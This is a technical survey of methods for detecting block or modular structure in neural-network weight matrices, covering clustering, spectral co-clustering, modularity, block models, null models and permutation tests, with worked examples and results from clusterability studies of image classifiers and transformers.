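Blocks are visible only when the rows and columns are in the right order, and a large matrix has too many possible orders to try them all. There are 92,378 ways to divide just 20 rows into two groups of ten. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, proved that finding the reordering with the most energy in two equal diagonal blocks is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Practical procedures look for groups using criteria that need less computation, and different criteria can give different groups for the same matrix.

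### Clustering rows by cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two rows compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}.$$

It is 1 for rows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular rows and −1 for opposite ones. A common way to turn similarities into groups is k-means:

1. Divide each row by its length.
2. Pick k starting centres, for example k of the rows.
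3. Assign each row to the most similar centre.
4. Replace each centre with the average of its rows, rescaled to length 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no row changes group.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every row on its own and keeps merging the two most similar groups.

In the small matrix from the first section, outputs 1 and 3 are both (3, 1, 1, 3), and outputs 2 and 4 are both (1, 3, 3, 1). The similarity is 1 within each pair and 12/20 = 0.6 between pairs, so k-means with two groups can recover the blocks.

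Cosine clustering assumes that the rows of a group are nearly multiples of one another, but a block doesn't require this. The rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) are nonzero only in the same two columns, yet their similarity is 0. Signs can also be arbitrary. In a gated MLP, reversing the sign of a neuron's row in the up matrix and of its column in the down matrix leaves the function unchanged. If output 3 in the small matrix becomes (−3, −1, −1, −3), its similarity to output 1 drops from 1 to −1, and two-group clustering tends to put it in a group by itself. Squaring the entries before comparing rows removes both problems, but it also discards signs that do matter.

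### Equal-sized groups of MLP neurons

To save computation, *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divides the MLP neurons of trained T5 models into equal groups, called experts, so that the model can compute only a few groups for each token. One of its methods applies balanced k-means to the neurons' input vectors, on the assumption that neurons with similar input vectors are active at the same time.

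Balanced k-means changes step 3 above by giving each of the k centres n/k places, where n is the number of neurons, and finding the assignment of neurons to places with the smallest total squared distance. Unlike cosine clustering, this method depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so a ReLU neuron's arbitrary scale can change its group unless one normalises the vectors first.

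Equal group sizes suit parallel hardware, but the method imposes them, so they don't show that a layer's real groups are equal in size. If a layer really had one group of 48 neurons and one of 16, dividing it into two groups of 32 would split the larger one. Zhang and colleagues chose 32 neurons per expert. Smaller experts would have made choosing among them take more computation, and larger ones would have included more inactive neurons. Their choice gives 128 experts in a T5-Large layer of 4,096 neurons, so 128 is not an estimate of how many modules the layer has.

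They also tried grouping neurons by how often and how strongly they fire together. For neurons n and m, with inputs h to the nonlinearity, they computed

$$\text{co-activation}(n,m)=\sum_x h_n^{(x)}h_m^{(x)}\,\mathbf 1\!\left[h_n^{(x)}>0,\ h_m^{(x)}>0\right]$$

over training examples x, and then split the resulting graph into equal parts with strong internal connections. Combined with a trained network for choosing experts, this worked better than clustering the weights. It needs data, however, and no longer tests whether the weights alone reveal the groups.

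A gated MLP has three weight matrices, so one must also choose which vectors to compare. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters the gate vectors and applies the same groups to the other two matrices. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) first sets aside the neurons with the highest average activation as a shared expert, then groups the rest by their activation patterns. Without the first step, each neuron that serves many kinds of input would have to be assigned to just one group.

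Researchers have used the same kind of grouping to study modularity. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) divides each MLP layer into 96 groups in a vision transformer and 128 in the language model Mistral. It also clusters randomly initialised versions of the models, which is useful because balanced k-means always returns the requested number of groups. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses 16 groups in T5 and compares them with random groups of neurons. Showing that such groups have separate functions requires evidence beyond the clustering.

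### Grouping rows and columns together

The methods above group only rows. Co-clustering also assigns each column to a group, so one calculation gives both the outputs and the inputs of each block.

#### Normalised cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph whose vertices are neurons and whose edges have the absolute values of the weights. For a single matrix, the graph has one vertex per row and one per column. A good grouping leaves little weight on the edges between groups. The normalised cut measures this as

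$$\operatorname{ncut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{g=1}^k\frac{W(X_g,\overline{X_g})}{\operatorname{vol}(X_g)},$$

where the numerator is the weight on edges leaving group g and the volume is the sum of all edge weights at each of its vertices. Dividing by the volume discourages the algorithm from cutting off a few weak channels.

Finding the best cut is also NP-hard, so spectral clustering solves an easier version. Let $D_r$ and $D_c$ be diagonal matrices containing the row and column sums of |W|. For a single matrix the steps are:

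1. Compute $N=D_r^{-1/2}|W|D_c^{-1/2}$.
2. Find the k strongest pairs of singular vectors of N, and divide each entry by the square root of its row or column sum.
3. Give each row and each column a point with k coordinates, one from each pair.
4. Run k-means on all the points together.

In the small matrix, every row and column sums to 8, so N = W/8, which has singular values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. N's second pair of singular vectors is the same as W's, and its signs separate the two blocks. Each block has volume 32, and 8 units of weight leave it, so the normalised cut is 8/32 + 8/32 = 0.5.

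The method ignores the signs of the weights and works best when the groups have similar volumes. A very low cut can be misleading. In some networks trained with weight decay, Filan and colleagues found cuts near zero, apparently because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks because the cuts did not describe most of the network.

#### Modularity Q

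Newman's modularity compares the connections within groups with the number expected if each vertex kept its total connection strength but connected at random. Lange and colleagues applied it to tables of similarity between units. If Ã is such a table, scaled so that its entries sum to 1, and P has a 1 wherever a unit belongs to a group, then

$$Q=\operatorname{Tr}(P^\top\tilde AP)-\operatorname{Tr}(P^\top\tilde A\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\tilde AP).$$

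A weight matrix has different things in its rows and columns, which calls for a small change. Write $e_{gh}$ for the share of the total energy in row group g and column group h, $a_g$ for the share in all of row group g, and $b_h$ for the share in all of column group h. Then

$$Q=\sum_g\left(e_{gg}-a_gb_g\right).$$

The two blocks of the small matrix each hold 0.45 of its energy, so Q = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

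Maximising Q exactly takes too much computation for large matrices. Lange and colleagues instead split the units repeatedly by the signs of eigenvectors, keeping only splits that raised Q. They then moved single units between groups at random, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q to escape a poor solution. The search determines the number of groups, but it tends to merge small ones. Merging groups g and h raises Q whenever $e_{gh}+e_{hg}>a_gb_h+a_hb_g$. With 50 groups of equal energy, the right-hand side is 2/2,500, or 0.08% of the total energy. Two groups together hold 4%, so merging them raises Q once more than 2% of their joint energy lies between them.

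#### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model describes how the matrix could have arisen. In a version for energies, every entry whose row is in group $g$ and whose column is in group $h$ has the same expected energy, $\omega_{gh}$. The groups need not line up along a diagonal, so the model can give a separate group to columns that every row uses.

Transformer channels often differ in overall strength, and the plain model can mistake this for a difference between groups. The degree-corrected model gives each row a strength $\theta_i$ and each column a strength $\phi_j$, so that the expected energy becomes $\theta_i\phi_j\omega_{gh}$. If one treats squared weights as counts with a Poisson distribution, fitting the two models amounts to maximising

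$$\text{plain: }\sum_{g,h}e_{gh}\ln\frac{e_{gh}}{n_gm_h},\qquad \text{corrected: }\sum_{g,h}e_{gh}\ln\frac{e_{gh}}{a_gb_h},$$

where $n_g$ and $m_h$ are the fractions of rows and columns in the groups. Squared weights are not really counts, so these are scores for comparing groupings rather than true likelihoods.

Suppose four rows have the following energies in two columns:

| | Column A | Column B |
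|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 90 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 9 |

Rows 1 and 2 each have 90% of their energy in column A, and rows 3 and 4 each have 90% in column B. Rows 1 and 3 are strong, and rows 2 and 4 are weak. With each column as its own group, the plain score is higher for pairing the rows by strength (0.389) than by column (0.368). The corrected score is 0.368 for pairing by column and 0 for pairing by strength.

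Both scores ignore the signs of the matrix entries. Maximizing either score is not enough on its own to choose the number of groups, because splitting a group never lowers the best score. The analyst has to fix the number beforehand or add a penalty for extra groups.

#### Fitting a block pattern directly

Ermakov's method takes a chosen pattern, such as four equal diagonal blocks. It holds the rows fixed and finds the column order that leaves the least energy outside the pattern, then holds the columns fixed and reorders the rows. The energy outside the pattern never increases, but the search can stop at an order that neither step can improve even though a better one exists. The method therefore runs the search from several starting orders.

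Ermakov tested the method on synthetic matrices, networks, correlation tables and attention patterns, but not on weight matrices. In sparse synthetic networks with signals below about 1.5 times the detection threshold, a better fit to the block pattern did not give a more accurate grouping. The method also assumes blocks of equal size unless the user supplies other sizes. When the true sizes were unequal, estimating them first by spectral clustering recovered most of the lost accuracy.

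### Dominant modes and active columns

Liu and colleagues give a rule that assigns rows by singular mode. It uses the strongest modes of the later matrix, $W_{k+1}=U\Sigma V^\top$. The energy of row r in mode a is

$$\omega_a(r)=\sigma_a^2U_{ra}^2.$$

Row r joins the group of its strongest mode if that mode's energy reaches a threshold and exceeds that of the second-strongest mode by a chosen margin. Other rows go to a residual group. The rule assumes that each group has its own mode.

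They then choose active columns separately for each group. They add columns in descending order of the group's energy each one holds, until the set holds a chosen share τ of that energy. A column can be active for several groups, although each row belongs to only one.

#### Two groupings of the small matrix

The small matrix has singular values 8 and 4, and every entry of its first two left singular vectors is 0.5 or −0.5. Each row therefore has energy 64 × 0.25 = 16 in the first mode and 16 × 0.25 = 4 in the second, a difference of 12. Under the mode rule, all four rows join the first mode's group if the margin is at most 12, and the residual group if it is larger. In both cases, the rule fails to separate the two blocks that cosine clustering found.

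The rule fails here because each mode spans both groups. If the threes stay and a small number ε replaces the ones, the singular values become 6 + 2ε and 6 − 2ε. The first mode adds the two blocks and the second subtracts them, so every row has energy in both modes, and the two energies differ by 12ε. A smaller ε makes the blocks cleaner but shrinks this difference, which leaves less basis for assigning a row to one mode. At ε = 0 the singular values are equal and the modes are arbitrary. If the blocks were perfectly separate, with threes in one and twos in the other, the singular values would be 6 and 4, each mode would stay within its own block, and the rule would work.

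For their heatmaps Liu and colleagues used cosine or spectral clustering, so this failure isn't evidence against the published patterns.

#### From active columns to a block-energy matrix

Now take the two groups from cosine clustering. With τ = 0.9, the active columns of outputs 1 and 3 are inputs 1 and 4, and those of outputs 2 and 4 are inputs 2 and 3. The block-energy matrix records the share

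$$E_{ij}=\frac{\|M[R_i,C_j]\|_F^2}{\|M[R_i,:]\|_F^2},$$

where M is the measured matrix, $R_i$ is row group i and $C_j$ is the active column set of group j. Raising τ to 0.95 means that each group needs a third column, and two columns tie for the place. Taking the lower-numbered one gives active sets {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}.

| Share of energy in | Group 1's columns, τ = 0.9 | Group 2's columns, τ = 0.9 | Group 1's columns, τ = 0.95 | Group 2's columns, τ = 0.95 |
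|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Outputs 2 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

At the higher threshold, the same weights appear to give each group more than half its energy in the other group's columns. The shares in a row now add up to more than 1 because the active sets overlap. Any report of a block-energy matrix therefore needs to include the threshold τ and the size of each active set.

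### What the procedures use and cost

The estimates below give the approximate number of basic arithmetic operations, ignoring constant factors, for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Where the number of groups matters, the estimates are for 16 groups.

| Procedure | Signs | Overlapping groups | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine k-means | used, unless squared first | no | 270 million per pass |
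| Balanced k-means | used | no | up to 69 billion per pass |
| Normalised cut | ignored | no | 17 million per singular vector, per iteration |
| Modularity Q | ignored | no | tens of millions per sweep over all channels |
| Stochastic block model on energies | ignored | no | tens of millions per sweep over all channels |
| Direct pattern fitting | ignored | no | 69 billion per reordering step |
| Mode rule with active columns | affect the modes, then ignored | columns only | one singular value decomposition, at least 69 billion |

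All of these methods are feasible for one matrix. Repeating direct pattern fitting over many starts, many layers and many random comparison matrices would take a lot of computation, and Ermakov lists the computation needed for large matrices as a limitation.

### Choosing the number of groups

Filan and colleagues used 12 groups throughout and repeated some experiments with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups. Only the experiments with 2 groups gave clearly different results. A similar check is useful for weight matrices, since a conclusion that holds for only one number of groups is weak. The singular values of N can suggest how many groups to try first. In the small matrix they drop from 0.5 to 0 after the second value, which suggests two groups, but large trained matrices may have no clear drop.

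Fewer, larger blocks cover more of the matrix, so the raw share of energy inside the blocks isn't enough to choose between patterns. Ermakov divides the share outside the pattern by $(1-\rho)^{3/2}$, where ρ is the fraction of cells inside it, and prefers the lowest score. For two blocks in the small matrix, 10% of the energy lies outside and ρ = 0.5, giving a score of 0.28. Four blocks of one cell each leave at least 55% outside with ρ = 0.25, giving at least 0.85, so two blocks score better. In synthetic tests, the score reliably identified patterns with four or more blocks, but when the true pattern had three, a broader or different pattern often scored lowest.

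Maximizing modularity Q also determines the number of groups, but a plain count is misleading when the groups differ greatly in size. Lange and colleagues report $e^H$, where $H=-\sum_g r_g\ln r_g$ and $r_g$ is the fraction of units in group g. Two equal groups give a value of 2, while two groups with 99% and 1% of the units give about 1.06. Their layers of 64 units rarely had more than six groups by this measure.

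Liu and colleagues treat the number of groups as separate from the number of singular modes they retain. Their mode rule can make one group per mode, but clustering can use any number of groups, so retaining 500 modes does not imply 500 groups.

### Stability and agreement

K-means can produce different groupings from different starting centres. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable in large image networks and raised the number of starts from 10 to 100. Keeping only the best run hides this instability, so it helps to compare the runs. The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by counting the pairs of rows that are together in both or apart in both, with a correction for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is exactly 0 for the small matrix's two groupings, one from cosine clustering and the other from the mode rule.

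The choice of starting centres can greatly affect the results in practice. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) describes a way to shrink mixture-of-experts language models by clustering neurons from their experts. The smaller model averaged 63.9 on two question-answering benchmarks when the starting neurons were chosen by the size of their gate vectors, 63.6 when they were evenly spaced, and 48.6 when they were random.

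A grouping can also be stable and still miss the blocks. Liu and colleagues prove that small changes to the weights leave a row's assignment unchanged if its strongest mode leads by enough. Let $Y_{ra}=\sigma_aU_{ra}$, let B bound the size of these values before and after the change, and let δ be the largest change in any of them. A lead of more than 4Bδ is enough if the row also clears the energy threshold comfortably. In the small matrix the lead is 12 and the largest value is 4, so the assignments stay the same for any δ up to about 0.64. The mode rule therefore reliably puts all four rows in one group, even though the matrix has two blocks.

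Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they use different information. Lange and colleagues compared eight measures of similarity between units in 249 small image classifiers. Groupings based on how inputs affect the units mostly agreed with one another, as did groupings based on how the units affect the output, but there was little agreement between the two families. Much of this difference was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it slightly. For an MLP, this result suggests that grouping neurons by their input weights, in the up matrix, may not match grouping them by their output weights, in the down matrix.

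Studies of mixture-of-experts models give mixed advice on what to compare. In *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons*, clustering neurons on their up and down vectors worked best, and leaving out either one hurt performance. Leaving out the gate vectors helped slightly. The paper takes this as support for comparing weights rather than activations, which doesn't quite follow, because gate vectors are weights too. For whole experts, *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that clustering by outputs works much better than clustering by weights. All these comparisons judge groupings by how well a compressed model performs, and the grouping that performs best may not have the clearest blocks.

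### How a grouping rule can create its own blocks

Every procedure here selects groups using the same numbers that a heatmap then displays, so some of the displayed order comes from the selection. This is clearest with the active-column rule. With τ = 0.9, each group's active columns hold at least 90% of its energy by definition, so the diagonal of the block-energy matrix will be bright even if the weights are random. The informative quantities are the number of columns each group needs and the amount of energy in the other groups' columns.

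The mode rule guarantees something too. If mode a strongly dominates row r, that row is close to $\sigma_aU_{ra}v_a^\top$, where $v_a$ is the mode's input direction. In the output-realized matrix, whose columns stand for modes of the earlier layer, the row becomes approximately

$$\sigma_aU_{ra}\,(v_a^\top U_k^{(R)}).$$

The rule groups rows that share a mode, so all rows in the group have nearly the same profile across the columns, up to a constant factor.

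The rule doesn't guarantee that the profile is concentrated in a few columns, or that different groups use different columns. Two perpendicular modes could have the profiles (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with half its energy in each column. Concentrated, separate profiles would therefore be a finding about how the two layers fit together. They would not be if the columns stood for the later matrix's own modes, because each row would then have its largest entry in its group's column by construction.

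Clustering the displayed matrix by cosine similarity has the same effect, because it places rows with similar profiles together. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to fix the clustering procedure in advance so they can't choose the most attractive of many orders. A fixed procedure can still group rows that are similar only by chance.

Choosing groups with one set of weights and measuring blocks in another removes more of the circularity. In a gated MLP, one could group the neurons by their gate and down vectors, then look for blocks in the up matrix, which the grouping did not use. Similarly, one can choose a group's active columns using half of its rows, then measure how much of the other half's energy those columns hold. If the row grouping used those columns, some circularity remains, so the comparison with random matrices is still necessary.

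## Comparing the result with chance

Blocks in a trained matrix are evidence of learned structure only if they are stronger than the blocks the same search finds in a matrix with no learned structure.

### How much order selection creates

Suppose we randomly divide the rows of a matrix of independent Gaussian noise with many columns into groups of g. For each group, we select the one-eighth of the columns where the group has the most energy. Each group will have more than an eighth of its energy in its selected columns, even though the matrix has no blocks, because we selected those columns for their high energy.

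The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Scale the entries to variance 1. A group's energy in one column is then a sum of g squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with g degrees of freedom and mean g. Write $f_g$ for its density. Keeping the top eighth means keeping every column whose energy exceeds a cutoff t, where $P(\chi^2_g>t)=1/8$. The expected share of the group's energy in those columns is

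$$\frac1g\int_t^\infty x\,f_g(x)\,dx=P(\chi^2_{g+2}>t),$$

because $x f_g(x)=g f_{g+2}(x)$. For g = 2, $P(\chi^2_2>t)=e^{-t/2}$, so t = 2 ln 8 ≈ 4.16 and the share is (1 + ln 8)/8 ≈ 0.385.

| Rows per group | Share in the group's own columns | Share in another group's columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| 512 | 0.14 | 0.125 |

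The off-diagonal share stays at an eighth because columns were assigned to the other groups using different rows. With two rows per group, the diagonal of the block-energy matrix is three times as bright as the rest, even though the weights are pure noise. These values are calculated for ideal noise, not measured on a network. Weights with more extreme values than Gaussian noise would make the diagonal even brighter.

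If each group instead keeps enough columns to hold 90% of its energy, the effect appears in the number of columns kept. In the same noise, a group of two rows needs 59% of the columns to reach 90%, and a group of 16 rows needs 82%. A group can therefore need fewer than all the columns without having any structure.

#### Clustering on the same data

The calculation above grouped rows at random, and grouping them by similarity brightens the diagonal further. The cosine similarity of two random rows with n columns has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Scaling both rows to length 1 and rotating them so that the first lies along an axis leaves their cosine unchanged and makes it equal to one coordinate of the second row. The squares of that row's n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, which is the variance of the cosine.

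The cosine similarity between two random rows has a standard deviation of 0.016 with 4,096 columns and 0.125 with 64. Clustering relies on the largest similarities, which are well above these values. Among 4,096 random rows, the row most similar to a given one typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with 4,096 columns, but about 0.43 with 64. When the columns of an interface matrix are singular modes, keeping fewer modes leaves fewer columns and so raises the similarities expected by chance.

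A rough calculation shows how grouping by similarity affects the blocks. Suppose a very large number of noise rows are each assigned to the most similar of eight random directions, and the top eighth of the columns is then kept for each group. With groups this large, random grouping would give a diagonal share of 0.125. Grouping by similarity gives about 0.17 with 16 columns and 0.14 with 64, and makes almost no difference with 4,096. These figures are for one round of assignment, and further rounds of k-means raise the diagonal share more by moving the centres towards their rows.

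The number of columns can also understate the problem. If a few modes hold much of the energy, random rows resemble one another more than 1/√n suggests. Let $\lambda_a$ be the energy of mode a. The standard deviation is then roughly $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_a\lambda_a\right)^2}{\sum_a\lambda_a^2}.$$

Suppose ten equal modes hold half the energy of a matrix with 4,096 columns, and the rest is spread evenly over the other modes. Then $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 40 and the standard deviation is about 0.16, ten times its value for Gaussian noise.

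*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same relation in activations. The researchers ran one permutation test at every layer of several models. Chance results varied most in layers whose activations had few effective dimensions, with rank correlations between spread and effective dimensions of −0.78 to −0.98. The spread widened with depth in some models and narrowed in another, so each layer needed its own chance level, as it would in a block search across layers.

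### Null models

A null model is a matrix that keeps chosen features of the trained matrix and destroys the rest. The more features it keeps, the more alternative explanations the comparison can rule out. The table lists null models roughly from least to most demanding.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it can rule out as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix | the size of the matrix and its total energy | selection in plain noise |
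| Untrained network | the architecture and the initial weights | the initialisation and the processing steps |
| Shuffled entries | every weight value, so also the zeros and the extremes | the distribution of weight sizes |
| Permuted channels | everything except which channel is which | depends on the permutation, as explained below |
| Same singular values, random singular vectors | the strength of every mode | a few dominant modes |
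| Matched row and column scales | the energy of every row and every column | strong and weak channels |

The order is only approximate, because a null model further down doesn't keep everything that the ones above it keep. For example, random singular vectors keep the strength of the modes but make the entries nearly Gaussian and even out the channels. A convincing result has to beat several null models.

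#### Permuting channels

Permuting whole rows and whole columns of a single matrix does not test the result of a block search, because the search reorders them anyway. Wang's control permutations would not help either, since they affect only position-by-position comparisons. Permuting whole channels is a useful null only for claims about position, such as blocks of neighbouring channels.

For an interface matrix $W_{k+1}W_k$, a different permutation gives a strong null. Inserting a random permutation $P$ to form $W_{k+1}PW_k$ connects the outputs of the earlier matrix to the inputs of the later one at random. Each matrix keeps its entries, singular values, and row and column energies, so any difference in the result comes from how the channels of the two matrices are matched. If the same few channels are strong in both matrices, $P$ also breaks that alignment. Permuting only among channels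 of similar strength preserves it.

#### Random singular vectors and matched scales

Randomising the singular vectors of W = UΣVᵀ means keeping Σ and replacing U and V with random orthogonal matrices. For an interface matrix, the original weight matrices are randomised first, and the interface is then rebuilt from them.

The last null model keeps the scale field, which is the profile of root-mean-square weight size across the rows or the columns. This matters because a few strong channels can look like a block. The procedure starts with Gaussian noise and multiplies each row by a factor that gives it the energy of the matching trained row. It then scales the columns the same way, which disturbs the rows slightly, so it alternates between the two until both match. Starting from the shuffled trained entries instead of noise also keeps some of their extreme values.

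#### Two null models for the small matrix

The 4-by-4 matrix from the first section shows how much the choice of null matters. It has eight threes and eight ones. The best order puts 90% of the energy in two equal diagonal blocks, which is the highest share these values allow.

There are 12,870 ways to arrange the sixteen entries. In 18 of them, some order of the rows and columns reaches 90%. A random shuffle of the entries therefore has a probability of 18/12,870, or about 0.0014, of doing as well as the original matrix.

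The second null keeps the energy of every row and every column at 20, as in the original. Each row and column must then have exactly two threes, which leaves only 90 arrangements. All 18 perfect arrangements are among them, so the chance of getting one is 18/90 = 0.2. The other 72 can all reach 70%. The result is therefore weak evidence against this null, although it looked like strong evidence against the first, because equal row and column energies already force a matrix this small to look fairly orderly. A large matrix can be arranged in far more ways under the same constraint, so a real pattern is more likely to stand out.

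### Running the comparison

The comparison is fair only if each null matrix goes through the same search as the trained one:

1. Fix the matrix, its coordinates, the grouping rule, the threshold for active columns and one summary number in advance. The summary could be the average diagonal share minus the average off-diagonal share.
2. Make B null copies of the original weights, and build any interface matrix from those copies.
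3. Run every step on each copy, including the choice of the number of groups and the same number of random starts.
4. Count the copies with a result at least as strong as the trained one, and call this count b. The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).
5. Report the trained result, the average and spread of the null results, and the p-value.

Measuring the trained matrix's groups in the null copies biases the comparison toward the trained matrix, because the search chose those groups to fit that matrix and was not run on the copies. Even if the trained matrix were pure noise, it would usually score higher than the copies.

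The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of copies. With 50 copies it is 1/51, or about 0.02, and a search through 200 unrelated matrices would produce about four results at that level by chance. To hold the chance of even one false positive to 5%, a Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.00025 for each matrix, which takes at least 3,999 copies. If the claim is about the whole network, testing one average over all the layers takes less computation.

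#### Effect size

A very small difference can have a small p-value. Filan and colleagues compared the normalised cuts of large image classifiers with those of 100 shuffled copies. A lower cut means cleaner groups. For ResNet-50 the cut was 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for the copies. That is only 1.4% lower, but about 60 standard deviations, because the copies hardly varied. For ResNet-18 the cut was 7.2% lower than the average, which was only about two standard deviations. A report should give both the difference in the original units and the number of standard deviations, because one can be large when the other is small.

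Standard deviations can also mislead when the null results don't follow a normal distribution. For the small matrix with matched scales, the average best share is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The observed 0.90 is two standard deviations above the average, which would mean p ≈ 0.02 for a normal distribution, but the exact p-value is 0.2.

Another option is to divide the result by the value for a random matrix. *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) does this for attention patterns averaged over text. Its score is low when a set of shifts of the token positions, either across the whole text or within blocks, barely changes the pattern. Small blocks give lower scores on any matrix, so choosing the block size by the raw score would favour them. Dividing by the score of a random matrix of the same size, under the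 same shifts, corrects for this. In four GPT-2-family models, the middle layers scored about 1.4 after this division, so they had less of this symmetry than a random matrix. Although Thornton measured attention patterns rather than weights, a raw diagonal share needs the same kind of correction because it also depends on the size and number of groups.

#### Held-out rows and columns

Measuring a group's active columns in rows that did not help choose them removes part of the selection bias. Splitting the columns as well removes the rest:

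1. Cluster the rows using half of the columns.
2. In the other half of the columns, use half of each group's rows to choose its active columns.
3. Measure how much energy the remaining rows have in those columns, compared with all the columns in that half.

In Gaussian noise, a group that keeps an eighth of the columns will on average have exactly an eighth of its held-out energy in those columns, because neither the group nor the columns were chosen using the held-out data. Holding out data leaves less for each step, so weak groups may go unnoticed.

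Using held-out data doesn't rule out the other explanations. If a few columns are strong in every row, the selection step will pick them for every group, and they will be strong in the held-out rows too. The off-diagonal shares then rise along with the diagonal ones, and only a null with matched column scales gives the right baseline.

### Networks tested against shuffled weights

The best-known tests of this kind are on image classifiers from 2020 and 2021. They are useful mainly as history, because none of the networks was a transformer.

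*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and pruned them until 90% of the weights were zero. The researchers divided each network into four groups of neurons and compared its normalised cut with those of 320 copies, made by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix. Each test covered ten networks:

| Training images | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | The same, trained with dropout |
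|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, made the groups stronger. The researchers had expected the opposite, because dropout encourages each neuron to draw on many others. Without dropout, five of the CIFAR-10 networks had worse groups than all of their shuffled versions. The researchers also acknowledge that the trained networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

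In a 2021 study that supersedes this one, Filan and colleagues used 12 groups and 50 shuffles for most networks. They also varied the training, including the use of L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. Their convolutional networks were a small one with three convolutional layers, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a larger VGG network trained on CIFAR-10.

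| Networks | Beat all 50 shuffles before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs, with dropout or no regularisation | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| MLPs, L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MLPs, L2 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Small convolutional, with dropout or no regularisation | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Small convolutional, L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small convolutional, L2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG, with dropout (with or without L2) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
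| VGG, without dropout | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

Even where the networks had a lower normalised cut than their shuffles, the differences were modest. Dividing the normalised cut by the number of groups gives roughly the fraction of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. For pruned MNIST networks with dropout, which had some of the clearest groups, this fraction was 70%, against 77% in the shuffles. For unpruned networks without dropout, it was 84%, against 85%. These groups were statistically detectable, but most of their connection weight went to other groups.

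The check with fewer groups compared each of 40 pruned MLPs with 320 shuffled versions of itself. No network beat all its shuffles with two groups, but 37 did with four, all 40 with seven, and 39 with ten.

#### What the shuffles missed

The L1 results show a weakness of shuffled entries as a null. After pruning, MNIST networks trained with L1 had an average cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. Shuffling probably scattered the few large weights and left many neurons almost disconnected, which made a low cut easy to find. The trained networks needed connected neurons to work. A null with matched row and column scales would have been a fairer comparison because it would have kept each neuron's total connection strength.

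A lower cut can also come from the weight distribution alone. Training ten small MLPs with a penalty that rewards groups lowered their average cut before pruning from 10.02 to 8.93. But the shuffles of these networks averaged 8.14, and only one of the ten networks had a lower cut than all of its own shuffles. After pruning, seven of the ten did, compared with four of ten trained without the penalty.

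Pruning might have left a modular pattern of connections in the pruned networks, whatever the remaining weights were. The researchers therefore shuffled only the nonzero weights among their existing positions. The trained networks they showed still had lower cuts than these copies, so the sizes of the remaining weights mattered. These copies had lower cuts than fully shuffled ones, so the positions mattered too.

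#### Whether learning produces the groups

Training on random images with random labels helped separate the effects of learning from those of the optimizer. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and none of 20 was more clustered than all its shuffles. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 20 made no difference in the 2021 study, although the 2020 version had found four exceptions among 20 networks. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clustered than their shuffles. In these MLPs, the groups seem to come from fitting the data, whether or not the data have any meaning.

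The evidence that groups reflect separate tasks was mixed. One experiment put two images side by side. In one version both showed the same class, and in the other the network had to add two unrelated class numbers, so processing the halves separately would be useful. All 20 measurements on the addition version (ten networks, each before and after pruning) beat their shuffles, compared with 13 of 20 on the same-class version. The researchers also expected networks trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines to have clearer groups than networks trained on the lines alone, but they did not.

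#### A test on a transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applies the method to a vision transformer, which processes images. It treats each MLP as a graph of 768 inputs, 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, and divides the graph into 12 groups. It compares the graph's normalised cut with those of 20 copies whose weights are shuffled within each matrix and, for pruned models, also with those of 20 copies that keep the positions of the surviving weights. The study concludes that pruning makes the weights, but not the computation, more modular.

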